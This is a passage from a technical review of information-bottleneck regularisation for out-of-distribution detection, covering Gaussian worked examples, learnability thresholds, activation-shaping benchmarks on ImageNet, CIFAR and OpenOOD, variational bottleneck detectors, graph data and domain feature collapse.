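At the optimum, D equals 1 − α/2, so the designer's choice of α sets the share of the available separation that the feature keeps. The table shows the results for β = 1. The last column gives the optimum when the loss includes only one direction of KL, where W² = 1/α − 1.

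| α | Best \|W\| | D (nats) | AUROC of Z̃ | Best \|W\| with one-way KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.95 | 0.99 | 75.9% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 4.36 | 0.95 | 75.5% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 73.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 69.1% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 63.8% | 0 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Without added noise, Z has an AUROC of 76.0%, so regularisation lowers the AUROC of the random feature at every α. At deployment, however, Mondal and colleagues use only the feature's mean, WZ, which ranks inputs exactly as Z does for any positive W. In this example, the bottleneck therefore sets the feature's scale but cannot improve the ranking.

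The solution is also fairly stable under small changes in the data. If the gap between the ID and OOD means rises from 1 to 1.1, the best |W| at α = 0.5 rises from 1.73 to 1.96. Without the bottleneck, there is no best W.

The paper plots a slightly different loss. Its appendix includes only one direction of KL and computes I(Z; Z̃) within a single class, which gives I(Z; Z̃ | Y), but still subtracts β I(Z̃; Y). By the identity above, the plotted curve for β = 1 therefore corresponds to the true bottleneck with β = 2. With the paper's α = 0.5, the plotted curve has its minimum at |W| ≈ 1.10. With one-way KL and the correct mutual information, the minimum at β = 1 is at |W| = 1. All these versions have a finite optimum, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's conclusion about this example.

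### When pure noise is the best feature

At β = 1 and α of 2 or more, the best W is zero, so the feature is pure noise and carries no information about Z or Y. This trivial solution is a known problem with the bottleneck itself. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) show in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that every data set has a threshold β₀ below which no feature does better than noise. This threshold is at least 1, because a feature cannot carry more information about Y than about Z.

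Wu and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 0 and 1, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. Networks trained with β below 3.25 did no better than guessing, and accuracy rose sharply above that value. Their formula guarantees that learning is possible in principle once β exceeds 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8, if the images of the two digits never overlap. They argue that limited network capacity raises the threshold in practice, because a weaker network distinguishes the classes less well.

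They also give an easily computed upper limit on the threshold. For any function h of the input, learning is possible if β exceeds the total variance of h divided by the variance of its class averages. In the Gaussian example with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the class averages of h(z) = z are 0 and 1, with variance 0.25. The total variance is 1.25, so the limit is 5. A better choice of h lowers it to about 4.9.

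Tavakoli and Bose (2026) state in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* that when both variables are Gaussian, the best feature includes a direction only if β exceeds 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between that direction and the target. In the example, ρ² = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so this threshold is also 5, even though Y takes only two values and so is not Gaussian.

The KL term in the full loss makes noise less attractive. For small W, D is about W², ½ ln(1 + W²) is about W²/2, and I(Z̃; Y) is about W²/8, so the loss is about

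W² [−1 + α(5 − β)/8].

If the bracket is negative, a small non-zero W is better than pure noise. For β between 1 and 5, noise is the best linear feature only if α is at least 8/(5 − β). This lower bound is 2 at β = 1, 4 at β = 3 and 8 at β = 4. Above β = 5, noise is not the best feature for any α.

With β = 10, the value used in most of the shaping examples, the best |W| is 2.20 at α = 0.5 and 1.39 at α = 2, and it approaches 1.0 as α increases. W stays finite for any β because the reward for information about Y is bounded, while the penalty for information about Z keeps growing.

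These thresholds assume equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. If 90% of inputs are ID, the variance of the class averages falls to 0.09 and the bottleneck's threshold rises from 5 to 12.1. At 99%, the threshold is about 102. D doesn't depend on the share of ID inputs, but the bottleneck term does, so the designer must choose a value for that share. A β that works on a balanced validation set may be too low for a deployment in which OOD inputs are rare.

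Noise can also overwhelm the signal because of how the network is trained. On four image data sets, Tavakoli and Bose compared networks trained from scratch with a bottleneck against small compressors trained on top of a frozen network. Mean accuracy over eight levels of compression was 57.3% for the networks trained from scratch and 65.6% for the compressors. Most of the gap came from strong compression, where the former collapsed. Freezing the network, as Mondal and colleagues do, may help avoid this failure.

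### Ties that remain

Applying an invertible function to Z̃ leaves every term of the full loss unchanged. D is unchanged for the reason given earlier, and the same argument applies to mutual information. Without further restrictions on the feature, a feature and any invertible transformation of it therefore still have the same loss. The bottleneck breaks ties only between features that keep different amounts of information about Z.

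In the Gaussian example, W = 1.73 and W = −1.73 have the same loss, and adding a constant to the feature doesn't change it. If the designer may also choose the noise level σ_c, only the ratio W/σ_c matters, so multiplying both by 10 leaves the loss unchanged. Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, show that in several dimensions, too, many pairs of linear map and noise have the same information cost. They fix the length of the map and vary the noise, while the original Gaussian solution fixed the noise and varied the map. Tavakoli and Bose also fix the noise, setting its covariance to the identity matrix without loss of generality.

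Fixing the noise is a harmless convention in that theory, but a detector's energy score depends on the scale of the features. Since Mondal and colleagues optimise both μ and σ_c, their loss cannot determine the scale of μ. That scale depends on the starting point, μ(z) = z, and on the initial noise level.

Invertible functions can also make a feature much harder to use. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) compares two networks on inputs that fall into four separate regions, with the classes alternating from one region to the next. One network places both regions of each class on the same side of a threshold, while the other's outputs still alternate. The bottleneck objective has the same value for both, although the second network needs a more complicated decision rule. Adding noise of a fixed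 size to the outputs helps because it blurs neighbouring outputs together, which favours placing regions of the same class next to each other.

### Why the noise is essential

Without noise, the bottleneck term is also ill-posed. Amjad and Geiger prove that if the input X has a continuous density and the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, the mutual information I(X; L) between X and a layer's output L is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The same holds for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. I(X; L) is infinite because these layers turn a continuous input into a continuous output without noise, and a real number known to unlimited precision carries infinitely many nats.

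In the Gaussian example without noise, I(Z; WZ) is infinite for every non-zero W and zero for W = 0. D is only 1 nat, so the full loss is also infinite for every non-zero W, while it is zero for W = 0. The regularised problem therefore has a solution, W = 0, but this makes the feature constant, so it cannot distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.

On a finite training sample, I(Z; Z̃) is finite but piecewise constant in W. If the sample contains 10,000 different values of Z and the map keeps them all distinct, I(Z; Z̃) equals ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats regardless of W. It changes only when two values merge or separate, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it. ReLU and step functions can produce the same plateaus even with continuous inputs.

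Estimating the information from a histogram hides the problem. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe studies that binned the outputs of noiseless networks and found that their estimate of I(X; L) rose and then fell during training. The true value could not have changed this way. Later work showed that the binned estimate measured how tightly the outputs clustered.

Adding noise with a continuous density makes I(Z; Z̃) finite and lets it vary smoothly with the map. The size of the noise then becomes part of the objective, since it determines which differences between outputs affect it. Amjad and Geiger argue that the reported successes of bottleneck training come from adding noise, including a decision rule, or replacing the mutual information with a better-behaved quantity, rather than from the bottleneck principle.

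This creates a mismatch in Mondal and colleagues' system. They optimise a noisy feature but deploy only its mean, μ(Z). Wherever μ has a slope, the deployed feature carries infinite information about a continuous Z, so under the training loss it would be infinitely worse than a constant feature. They leave using the full random feature to future work.

### Infinite separation at a finite price

The Gaussian example has a finite optimum because its ID and OOD distributions overlap, which limits D. If they don't overlap, the bottleneck can fail to bound the objective. In the earlier case where Z is exactly 0 on ID data and 1 on OOD data, D equals W², but I(Z; Z̃) cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats because Z has only two values. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the bottleneck term is zero for every W, and the loss falls to minus infinity as W grows. Increasing α doesn't help, because the bottleneck term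 stays bounded while D grows without limit.

Rare outliers cause the same failure with an even smaller information penalty. In the earlier instability example, one OOD input in a million had a value that never occurs in ID data. A feature that flags only this value carries less than 0.00001 nats about Z. The designer can still make D as large as desired by moving the flagged output further from the rest. The full loss then favours this useless feature over a moderately useful one with a finite D.

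The inverse Gaussian variant has this problem too. Its density vanishes so quickly near the ID mean that KL(ID ‖ OOD) is infinite even for the raw feature Z. A feature can make D arbitrarily large by dividing the values near the ID mean into bands, each half as far from the mean as the last. With the parameters given earlier, each new band adds about 3 nats to D. The bands contain fewer and fewer inputs, so the total information needed to tell them apart stays finite. The full loss therefore has no minimum for this density, whatever the value of α. Mondal and colleagues report that the loss gave well-posed problems for the more complex densities, but they solved it on a grid of values, which cannot resolve arbitrarily narrow bands.

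Replacing D with a bounded measure removes the problem. Jensen–Shannon divergence equals I(Z̃; Y) when ID and OOD inputs are equally common, so putting it in place of D gives

α [I(Z; Z̃) − (β + 1/α) I(Z̃; Y)].

The rest of the loss is an ordinary bottleneck with a larger β and can never fall below −(1 + αβ) ln 2, so only the KL term can make the full loss unbounded below. Dropping the KL term removes the extra protection against pure noise, but raising β above the learnability threshold can restore that protection.

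### What compression deletes

The bottleneck keeps information about Y, and Y depends on which outliers the designer used. Suppose a coordinate has the same distribution on ID data and on the assumed OOD data, with standard deviation 1. Passing it on with weight W adds nothing to D or to I(Z̃; Y), but adds (α/2) ln(1 + W²) to the loss. The best weight is therefore zero for any positive α and any β. Maximising D alone allows the designer to keep such a coordinate, but the bottleneck deletes it. In the earlier two-coordinate example, it would delete the second coordinate, the only one that revealed the later outliers.

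The bottleneck can therefore prevent the information loss that worries Mondal and colleagues, but only for the OOD data that defines Y. The deleted information is irrelevant if the auxiliary outliers or the assumed density cover every kind of input that will arrive later; otherwise, stronger regularisation makes the information loss worse.

Compression can also delete information about the assumed outliers themselves when it works one coordinate at a time. Suppose a coordinate's ID and OOD means are δ standard deviations apart. For linear features and equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the loss keeps the coordinate only if

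δ² > 4α / (8 + α(β − 1)).

At α = 1 and β = 10, the gap must exceed 0.49. The sum of 100 independent coordinates, each with a gap of 0.4, separates the two groups by four standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 99.8%, yet the coordinate-wise loss turns all 100 into noise. A joint bottleneck could avoid this by passing on the sum as a single feature with a gap of 4. The exact Gaussian solution works this way, first combining the coordinates into the directions most correlated with the target.

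The deployed system has a different weakness. It applies one function to every coordinate, and the function fitted to the ResNet-50 sets all activations below 0.52 to zero. The system therefore cannot detect an unfamiliar input that differs from ID data only in activations below that threshold.

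## How bottleneck-based detectors perform

The shaping function that Mondal and colleagues took from their theory does well on standard benchmarks, but they tuned it for detection and not with the bottleneck loss. The results therefore support the family of shapes more than the regulariser. Networks trained with a bottleneck from the start give more direct evidence about the regulariser. They can detect unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary networks do, but a score that detects noise may fail to detect inputs from an unseen class.

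### The seven parameters

The function has three straight pieces. It can jump at the first breakpoint but is continuous at the second. Its seven parameters are the two breakpoints, three heights (at zero, just before the first breakpoint and just after it), and the slopes of the last two pieces.

In the 2026 extension, Mondal and colleagues place the breakpoints at percentiles of the absolute ID activations. The first lies between the 15th and 85th percentiles, and the second is at least 10 percentage points higher, up to the 99th. The jump can only go upwards, the middle slope lies between 0 and 2, and the last slope lies between −3 and 3. They tune the function to maximise the AUROC of the energy score. The first 80 trials are random, and they choose the last 20 with a Gaussian process fitted to those results.

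This family includes several older methods as special cases, provided their values fall within the search range. With no jump and a slope of 1 everywhere, the activations stay the same and the detector uses plain energy scoring. Making the last piece flat gives ReAct, and also setting the first piece to zero gives VRA. A perfect search would therefore never do worse than these methods on the tuning data, so a useful comparison needs outliers that were not used for tuning.

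### ImageNet and CIFAR

The first benchmark uses four networks trained on ImageNet-1k and eight OOD collections, ranging from photographs of plants and animals to textures and handwritten digits. The table gives the average FPR95. The two ASH variants prune the activations of an intermediate layer and then adjust the rest, so they do more than apply one function to each activation.

| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 |
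|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain energy | 60.97% | 61.40% | 73.96% | 74.89% |
| ReAct | 42.29% | 54.19% | 73.82% | 76.16% |
| VRA | 37.97% | 49.98% | 98.39% | 99.58% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 39.75% | 51.77% | 69.52% | 72.17% |
| Piecewise linear function | 35.82% | 46.97% | 67.73% | 66.67% |
| ASH-B | 35.97% | 43.59% | 94.87% | 93.72% |
| ASH-S | 34.70% | 43.84% | 99.48% | 99.42% |

On the ResNet-50, the piecewise function lowers FPR95 by 25 percentage points compared with plain energy scoring. ReAct alone achieves about three quarters of this improvement, and VRA about nine tenths. The piecewise function's advantage is clearest on the two vision transformers (ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-16), where VRA and ASH do about as well as guessing, or worse. It has the lowest FPR95 on both, although the method of Zhao and colleagues has a higher AUROC on ViT-B-16 (82.66% compared with 81.06%). ASH-S beats the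 piecewise function on the ResNet-50, and both ASH variants beat it on MobileNetV2.

The function did worst against its rivals on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, where four methods beat it. Its FPR95 was 64.15%, compared with 52.41% for ASH-S, one of the four. On two small networks of another type, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had the lowest FPR95 but a lower AUROC than plain energy scoring (81.67% against 82.84%, and 73.53% against 75.30%). Mondal and colleagues tuned the function to minimise FPR95 in these experiments, which may have improved detection at that threshold at the expense of others.

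### The OpenOOD benchmarks

For the 2026 extension, Mondal and colleagues also used OpenOOD, a standard collection of OOD tests. The table gives the average AUROC for the piecewise function and some competing methods. KNN scores an input by its distance to the nearest ID features, and RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
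| Piecewise linear function | 91.40% | 80.60% | 89.60% | 89.00% |
| Plain energy | 90.00% | 80.15% | 88.07% | 84.03% |
| VRA | 89.31% | 80.53% | 88.26% | 87.77% |
| ASH | 77.42% | 79.79% | 90.06% | 88.71% |
| KNN | 92.19% | 81.66% | 89.29% | 82.55% |
| RMDS | 91.40% | 82.00% | 86.23% | 82.63% |

The piecewise function ranks third, third, second and first on the four benchmarks, and no other method is in the top three on all of them. Its second place on ImageNet-200 seems to come from an averaging error. That benchmark has two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets, but the published averages for ASH and most other competing methods match a two-to-four weighting of near-OOD to far-OOD results. With a two-to-three weighting for every method, the piecewise function ranks first, with 89.60% against 89.29% for ASH.

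Some of the other differences are too small to mean much. On CIFAR-100, the function leads VRA by 0.07 points, but its result has a standard deviation of 1.24. On ImageNet-1k, it leads ASH by 0.29 points, and the comparison includes no standard deviations.

Most of the improvement is on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1k, the function raises the AUROC of plain energy scoring from 89.47% to 96.24% on the far-OOD sets, but only from 75.89% to 78.15% on the near-OOD sets. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, it does slightly worse than plain energy scoring.

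### Covariate shift

Mondal and colleagues then tested the ImageNet-1k detector, without retuning it, on eight kinds of covariate shift. Its average AUROC was 71.23%, the second highest in the comparison. ASH came third with 70.44%, and plain energy scoring had 69.04%.

Two thirds of the gain over plain energy scoring comes from one of the eight sets, images generated by BigGAN. Plain energy scoring has an AUROC of 42.39% on this set, so it tends to rate the generated images as more familiar than real ones. The piecewise function raises this to 53.97%, which is still close to chance. It also does better than plain energy scoring on corrupted images and on two kinds of adversarial image, which are altered to mislead the network. It does slightly worse on the other four sets, which include images from Stable Diffusion and drawings of ImageNet classes.

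### What the benchmarks can test

None of these benchmarks compares results with and without the bottleneck term. Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison for total variation by replacing it with other divergences. A direct test would run the gradient algorithm with several values of α, including some near zero, and use each resulting function in the detector. Mondal and colleagues describe how to use the algorithm's output when the ID and OOD distributions have a known form, but they use the tuned piecewise function in their benchmarks.

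A detector can perform well even when the activations don't follow its assumed densities. ID and OOD activations both looked Laplace-distributed on MobileNetV2, and both had many zeros on ViT-L-16. Neither network matched the cases in the theory, yet the piecewise function had the lowest FPR95 of the methods that shape each activation separately. It may be flexible enough to suit many networks.

How well a benchmark tests a detector on unfamiliar data depends on which outliers were used for tuning. For the first ImageNet benchmark, these were images of pure Gaussian noise, which look nothing like the test photographs, so the improvement in FPR95 from 60.97% to 35.82% carried over to very different data. For the CIFAR networks in that study, the tuning outliers came from iSUN, a collection of scenes that is also one of the eight test sets, and the ID tuning images were the CIFAR test images.

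The OpenOOD tests have a similar overlap. The tuning outliers came from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet ones, and each collection is also a test set in the same benchmark. Mondal and colleagues follow OpenOOD's protocol but don't say whether the tuning and test images are separate. Even if they are, images from one collection resemble each other more than they resemble the outliers a deployed system may encounter.

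### Noisier outliers and stronger compression

One experiment connects the bottleneck term to detection. Mondal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet validation images at five levels, with standard deviations from 25 to 255, and treated the noisy copies as OOD. As the noise increased, most activations of the ResNet-50 shrank towards zero, but large spikes became more common.

For each noise level, they tuned the piecewise function for detection and then estimated its bottleneck term, I(Z; Z̃) − β I(Z̃; Y), assuming a Laplace density for the OOD activations. The term fell as the noise increased. They conclude that noisier OOD data needs stronger regularisation, which would be consistent with clipping to remove large spikes.

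This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not test how detection changes with the strength of the regularisation. It tuned the function first and measured the bottleneck term afterwards. The term can be lower because the feature carries less information about Z or because it carries more about Y. Only the first is stronger compression, and the experiment reports just the combined term. The term also depends on the noise level assumed for the feature.

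### Training the network with a bottleneck

A variational bottleneck compresses the features while the network learns its task. Its target is the class label instead of the ID/OOD label Y, so it needs no outliers. The encoder turns an input x into a Gaussian distribution over codes, p(z̃ | x), and a classifier predicts the class c from a random draw. The loss for one input is

−E[ln q(c | z̃)] + β KL(p(z̃ | x) ‖ m(z̃)),

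where E averages over the random draws, q(c | z̃) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, and m is a reference density shared by all inputs. Here β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means stronger compression, whereas in the loss of Mondal and colleagues β multiplied the reward for information about Y.

The KL term is called the rate. Averaged over the training inputs, it equals

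I(X; Z̃) + KL(p(z̃) ‖ m),

so it is an upper limit on the information that the code carries about the input. The rate of a single input can also serve as a detection score. Suppose the code has one dimension and m is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input with exactly this distribution of codes has a rate of zero. If the encoder instead gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the rate is 4.8 nats.

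Training lowers the rate only on ID inputs, so unfamiliar inputs may keep higher rates, but the loss does not guarantee this. The approach resembles Deep SVDD because, with this reference density, the rate includes half the squared distance from the code's mean to the origin. If β is not too large, the classification term discourages the network from giving every input the same code.

### Clothes, digits and noise

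In an early demonstration, *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, 2018) trained a network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The code had only three dimensions, and m was a learned mixture of 200 Gaussians. Accuracy was 92.8% with the bottleneck, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary network.

They compared the rate with the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. They also tried the ordinary network with its logits divided by 100, a form of temperature scaling. The table gives the FPR95 for each score.

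| OOD images | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, entropy after scaling | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 79.5% | 0.6% | 43.8% | 9.6% |
| MNIST digits | 78.4% | 41.9% | 63.3% | 27.3% |
| Clothes flipped left to right | 86.7% | 77.1% | 81.1% | 73.0% |
| Clothes flipped upside down | 64.5% | 38.5% | 45.0% | 34.4% |

The rate beats the ordinary network's unscaled entropy on all four sets, but the simple scaling step removes much of this advantage. With scaling, the ordinary network does far better than the rate on noise and has a higher AUROC on upside-down clothes (92.1% compared with 89.7%). Alemi and colleagues mention that scaling improved the bottleneck network too, but they don't report those results.

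The rate and the entropy measure different things. A picture of a handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate, although the classifier assigned nearly all the probability to the bag class. Other pictures had low rates, but the classifier split the probability between two kinds of clothing.

This difference matters more in the experiments in *VNDUQE* (Gondkar, Radha and Deng, 2026), which trained networks on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treated the missing digit, usually 8, as OOD. The encoder had fully connected layers and a 256-dimensional code, and m was a standard Gaussian. Setting β to 0.001 instead of 0 lowered the average rate on the training data from 3,021 to 16 nats and left accuracy at about 98.4%. Identifying one of nine equally likely digits takes only ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats, so the code could still hold much more information than the class.

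The table gives the AUROC of each score. Confidence is the maximum softmax probability, and the combined rule flags an input if either its rate or its entropy is too high.

| OOD data | β = 0, confidence | Bottleneck, confidence | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | 89.4% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 68.8% | 86.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.8% | 56.7% | 56.1% | 100% | 100% |
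| Uniform noise | 88.4% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | 74.2% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 80.8% | 94.7% |

The rate detects noise perfectly, but entropy is the better score for the unseen digit. Compression made the classifier's confidence a better signal for the unseen digit and for clothes, but almost useless for noise. Adding the bottleneck while keeping the old confidence score would lower the average AUROC over the four sets from 85.0% to 72.3%.

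The combined rule has the highest average, 95.3%, but half of the test sets are noise, which the rate alone detects. On the digit 8, the rule does worse than both entropy alone and the confidence of the network without compression. Gondkar and colleagues set each score's threshold to flag 5% of the known digits. The combined rule flags an input when either score exceeds its threshold, so its false alarm rate is between 5% and 10%, above the intended 5%.

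The digit 8 was also the easiest of the ten to detect with entropy. When each digit was left out in turn and training ran for fewer epochs, the AUROC of entropy ranged from 87.4% to 96.0%, with an average of 90.7%. The AUROC of the rate ranged from 50.9% for the digit 0 to 84.4% for the digit 9, with an average of 72.6%.

### When an unfamiliar input has a low rate

In the main experiment, eights had an average rate of 13.4 nats, compared with 16.0 nats for the known digits. Gondkar and colleagues suggest that the encoder had learned to compress loops from other digits, such as 0, 6 and 9, and could therefore compress an 8 easily. Given the lower average for eights, the AUROC of 68.8% is surprising for a rule that flags high rates. A few known digits with very high rates could have raised their average, or the AUROC may have been calculated by treating low rates as unfamiliar.

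A single reference density can cause low rates in another way. Suppose the codes of two familiar classes have means of −3 and 3, the code of an unfamiliar input has a mean of 0, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. If the reference density m is a standard Gaussian, the familiar inputs have a rate of 4.5 nats and the unfamiliar one has a rate of zero, so the score wrongly ranks the unfamiliar input as the more familiar.

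*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) addresses this with the Distance Aware Bottleneck. It replaces the single reference density with a learned codebook, a small set of distributions that summarise the codes of the training inputs. An input's score is its distance from the codebook. In the example, a codebook with entries at −3 and 3 gives the familiar inputs a distance of zero from their nearest entry, and the unfamiliar input a distance of 4.5 nats. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, this method detected OOD images far better than an ordinary variational bottleneck.

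### Graph data

The clearest comparison of detectors with and without a bottleneck is on graph data. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) classifies the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and tries to detect OOD nodes. Depending on the data set, these have altered links or features, belong to classes absent from training, or come from another region or period.

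The full method, TIDE, trains one network on the features and links together, a second on the features alone, and a third on the links alone. Each network has a bottleneck with the class label as its target. Further penalties discourage the three networks from encoding the same information. They also apply to any dependence between features and links that the first network leaves unexplained, which TIDE treats as misleading. At deployment, TIDE uses only the first network to compute an energy score for each node, then mixes that score with those of the node's neighbours.

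The table gives the FPR95 for ordinary training, for training with the bottleneck terms alone, and for the full method. All three use the same energy score.

| Data | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50.53% | 22.20% | 20.09% |
| Citeseer | 60.85% | 37.42% | 30.79% |
| Pubmed | 37.71% | 16.85% | 12.75% |
| Twitch | 81.18% | 67.26% | 46.60% |
| ogbn-Arxiv | 87.90% | 84.93% | 83.65% |

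The bottleneck accounts for most of the improvement on the first three data sets, which are citation networks with mostly artificial shifts. On Twitch, a set of social networks from different regions, the extra penalties help more than the bottleneck. On ogbn-Arxiv, a much larger citation network, neither makes much difference. A variational bottleneck also adds noise to the features, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of compression from that of noise. Training with the same noise but no compression penalty would help tell them apart.

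Wang and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that a bottleneck makes the classifier more certain on ID data and less certain on OOD data. They prove that OOD codes contain at least as much information irrelevant to the label as ID codes. The two amounts could be equal, so the proof doesn't guarantee a gap in certainty. The MNIST experiments show that the gap can be small. The compressed network's average entropy on uniform noise was 0.10 nats, out of a possible 2.2, so its predictions were nearly certain even though the images contained no digits.

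TIDE also doesn't beat every detector for graphs. DeGEM, a 2025 method that models the energy of nodes across several steps of the graph, had a lower FPR95 than TIDE in three of four comparisons on Cora and Pubmed. On Pubmed with altered features, DeGEM's FPR95 was 1.70% and TIDE's was 12.53%. Adding the TIDE objective to DeGEM lowered its FPR95 in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 11.6 percentage points.

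## What compression costs

The bottleneck used by Mondal and colleagues keeps only information about the OOD data that the designer collected or assumed. It can therefore delete the only sign of an outlier that appears later, as in the two-coordinate example.

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) cites a general form of this objection, the 2020 No Free Generalization theorem. If compression reduces the information that a feature carries about the input, there is always some label that the original feature helps to predict and the compressed one doesn't.

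In the earlier example with four input categories, the bottleneck merged categories 3 and 4 because they had the same likelihood ratio on the training outliers. Suppose later OOD inputs fall into the four categories with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1, while ID inputs still fall into each with probability 0.25. With four separate categories, D is 0.208 nats. With categories 3 and 4 merged, the OOD and ID distributions are identical, so D is zero.

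The theorem guarantees only that such a label exists. In practice, the damage depends on which inputs occur and what the compression was meant to keep.

### Class labels and ID/OOD labels

Compressing a feature for classification removes different information from compressing it for detection. Suppose a network classifies tissue in microscope slides of the colon. Its feature must keep the differences between tissue types, but it can lose the information that the image is a slide, because every training image is one. If the target is instead the ID/OOD label Y and the training outliers are chest X-rays, the feature must separate slides from X-rays but can lose the differences between tissue types.

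| Target | What the feature keeps | OOD inputs the detector may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | Differences between the training classes | Images from another domain |
| ID/OOD label | Differences between ID data and the training outliers | Other kinds of outlier |
| Artificial task on unlabelled data | Whatever that task requires | New classes from the same domain |

The last row comes from Yang, Yu and Desell, who prove that if an artificial training task depends only on features that are independent of the class, a fully compressed representation carries no information about the class. In one of their examples, a network trained on unlabelled faces responded weakly to eyebrows and mouths, and the detector failed to detect unfamiliar facial expressions.

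### Domain feature collapse

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a corresponding result for classifiers. Their theorem has three premises:

1. The input x consists of two independent parts, domain features x_d and class features x_y, and in the training data x_y alone determines the class c.
2. All training inputs come from one domain, such as colon slides.
3. The representation z keeps all the information about the class and, among such representations, minimises I(x; z) − β I(z; c).

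The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, so z carries no information about the domain features. The published proof compares representations that depend on x_y, on x_d or on both, but a shorter argument gives the same result. The information in z splits as in the earlier bottleneck, now with the class as the target:

I(x; z) = I(z; c) + I(x; z | c).

The first part is the same for every representation that satisfies the sufficiency condition. The second has a minimum of zero, which a network can reach by outputting only the class, because z then depends on the input only through the class, which is independent of x_d. With ten equally common classes, this representation carries ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. An independent domain feature with two equally likely values would add 0.69 nats without any benefit.

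Independence can fail if, for example, one hospital's scanner produces most of the images of one disease. Information about the scanner then helps predict the disease, so the network may keep some of it. The second premise matters less for broad collections such as ImageNet, whose classes cover many domains. Yang and colleagues argue that such collections have almost no domain features to lose, which would explain why the problem rarely appears on standard benchmarks.

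Even if all three premises hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that detection fails. It describes z on the training distribution, but a detector also receives inputs from outside that distribution. Suppose the brightness of every training image lies between 0 and 1, and one unit of the network outputs max(0, brightness − 1). The unit outputs zero on all training images, so it adds no information and the bottleneck doesn't penalise it. On an image with brightness 1.5 it outputs 0.5, which a detector could flag. A network without this unit has the same loss, so the objective doesn't favour either network.

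### Pretrained and fine-tuned features

Yang and colleagues tested detectors on 11 narrow data sets, including colon slides, satellite images, butterflies and playing cards. In each of five runs, they withheld a random third of the classes from training. The withheld classes were the in-domain OOD data, and images from elsewhere, including digits, house numbers and textures, were the out-of-domain data.

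The table gives the average FPR95 for ten of the data sets, excluding a collection of rock photographs. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a broad range of images. The nearest-neighbour score is the earlier KNN score.

| Features | Score | Out-of-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 25.4% | 61.9% |
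| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Maximum softmax probability | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 16.2% | 59.9% |

With the pretrained features, the detector misses 0.9% of out-of-domain inputs and 79.7% of in-domain ones. With the fine-tuned ResNet and the softmax score, it misses 38.9% and 61.8%, respectively. Because these two detectors differ in network and score as well as training, the two DINOv2 rows are a better comparison: they share an architecture and a type of score. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the narrow task made out-of-domain detection much worse and in-domain detection better, as expected if training preserves class differences while reducing domain differences.

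But the features still contain some domain information, even though some scores don't use it. On the same ResNet features, the Mahalanobis score missed fewer than half as many out-of-domain inputs as the softmax score. With colon slides as ID data, the energy score missed 70.7% and the Mahalanobis score 12.5%. On fine-tuned DINOv2 features for the same slides, the Mahalanobis score missed 0.3%. On food photographs, however, it still missed 52.1% with the ResNet.

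Yang and colleagues interpret such results through Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for a given amount of information. If half the inputs are out-of-domain, a detector that is right 80% of the time needs at least 0.193 nats of information about the domain. Good detection therefore proves that this information is present, but poor detection doesn't rule it out, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown I(x_d; z) to be zero.

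### Two detectors in two feature spaces

Their remedy is to keep the pretrained network and use it as a filter before the ordinary detector:

1. Compute the input's nearest-neighbour distance in the pretrained DINOv2 features, using 50 neighbours by default.
2. If the distance exceeds the value that covers 99% of training images, flag the input as out-of-domain.
3. Otherwise, pass it to a detector that uses the fine-tuned classifier's features.

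With the fine-tuned ResNet and a nearest-neighbour detector in the last step, the filter lowered out-of-domain FPR95 from 25.8% to 2.5%. In-domain FPR95 barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%, because most inputs from the withheld classes pass the filter. The method therefore restores lost domain information but doesn't improve detection of new classes.

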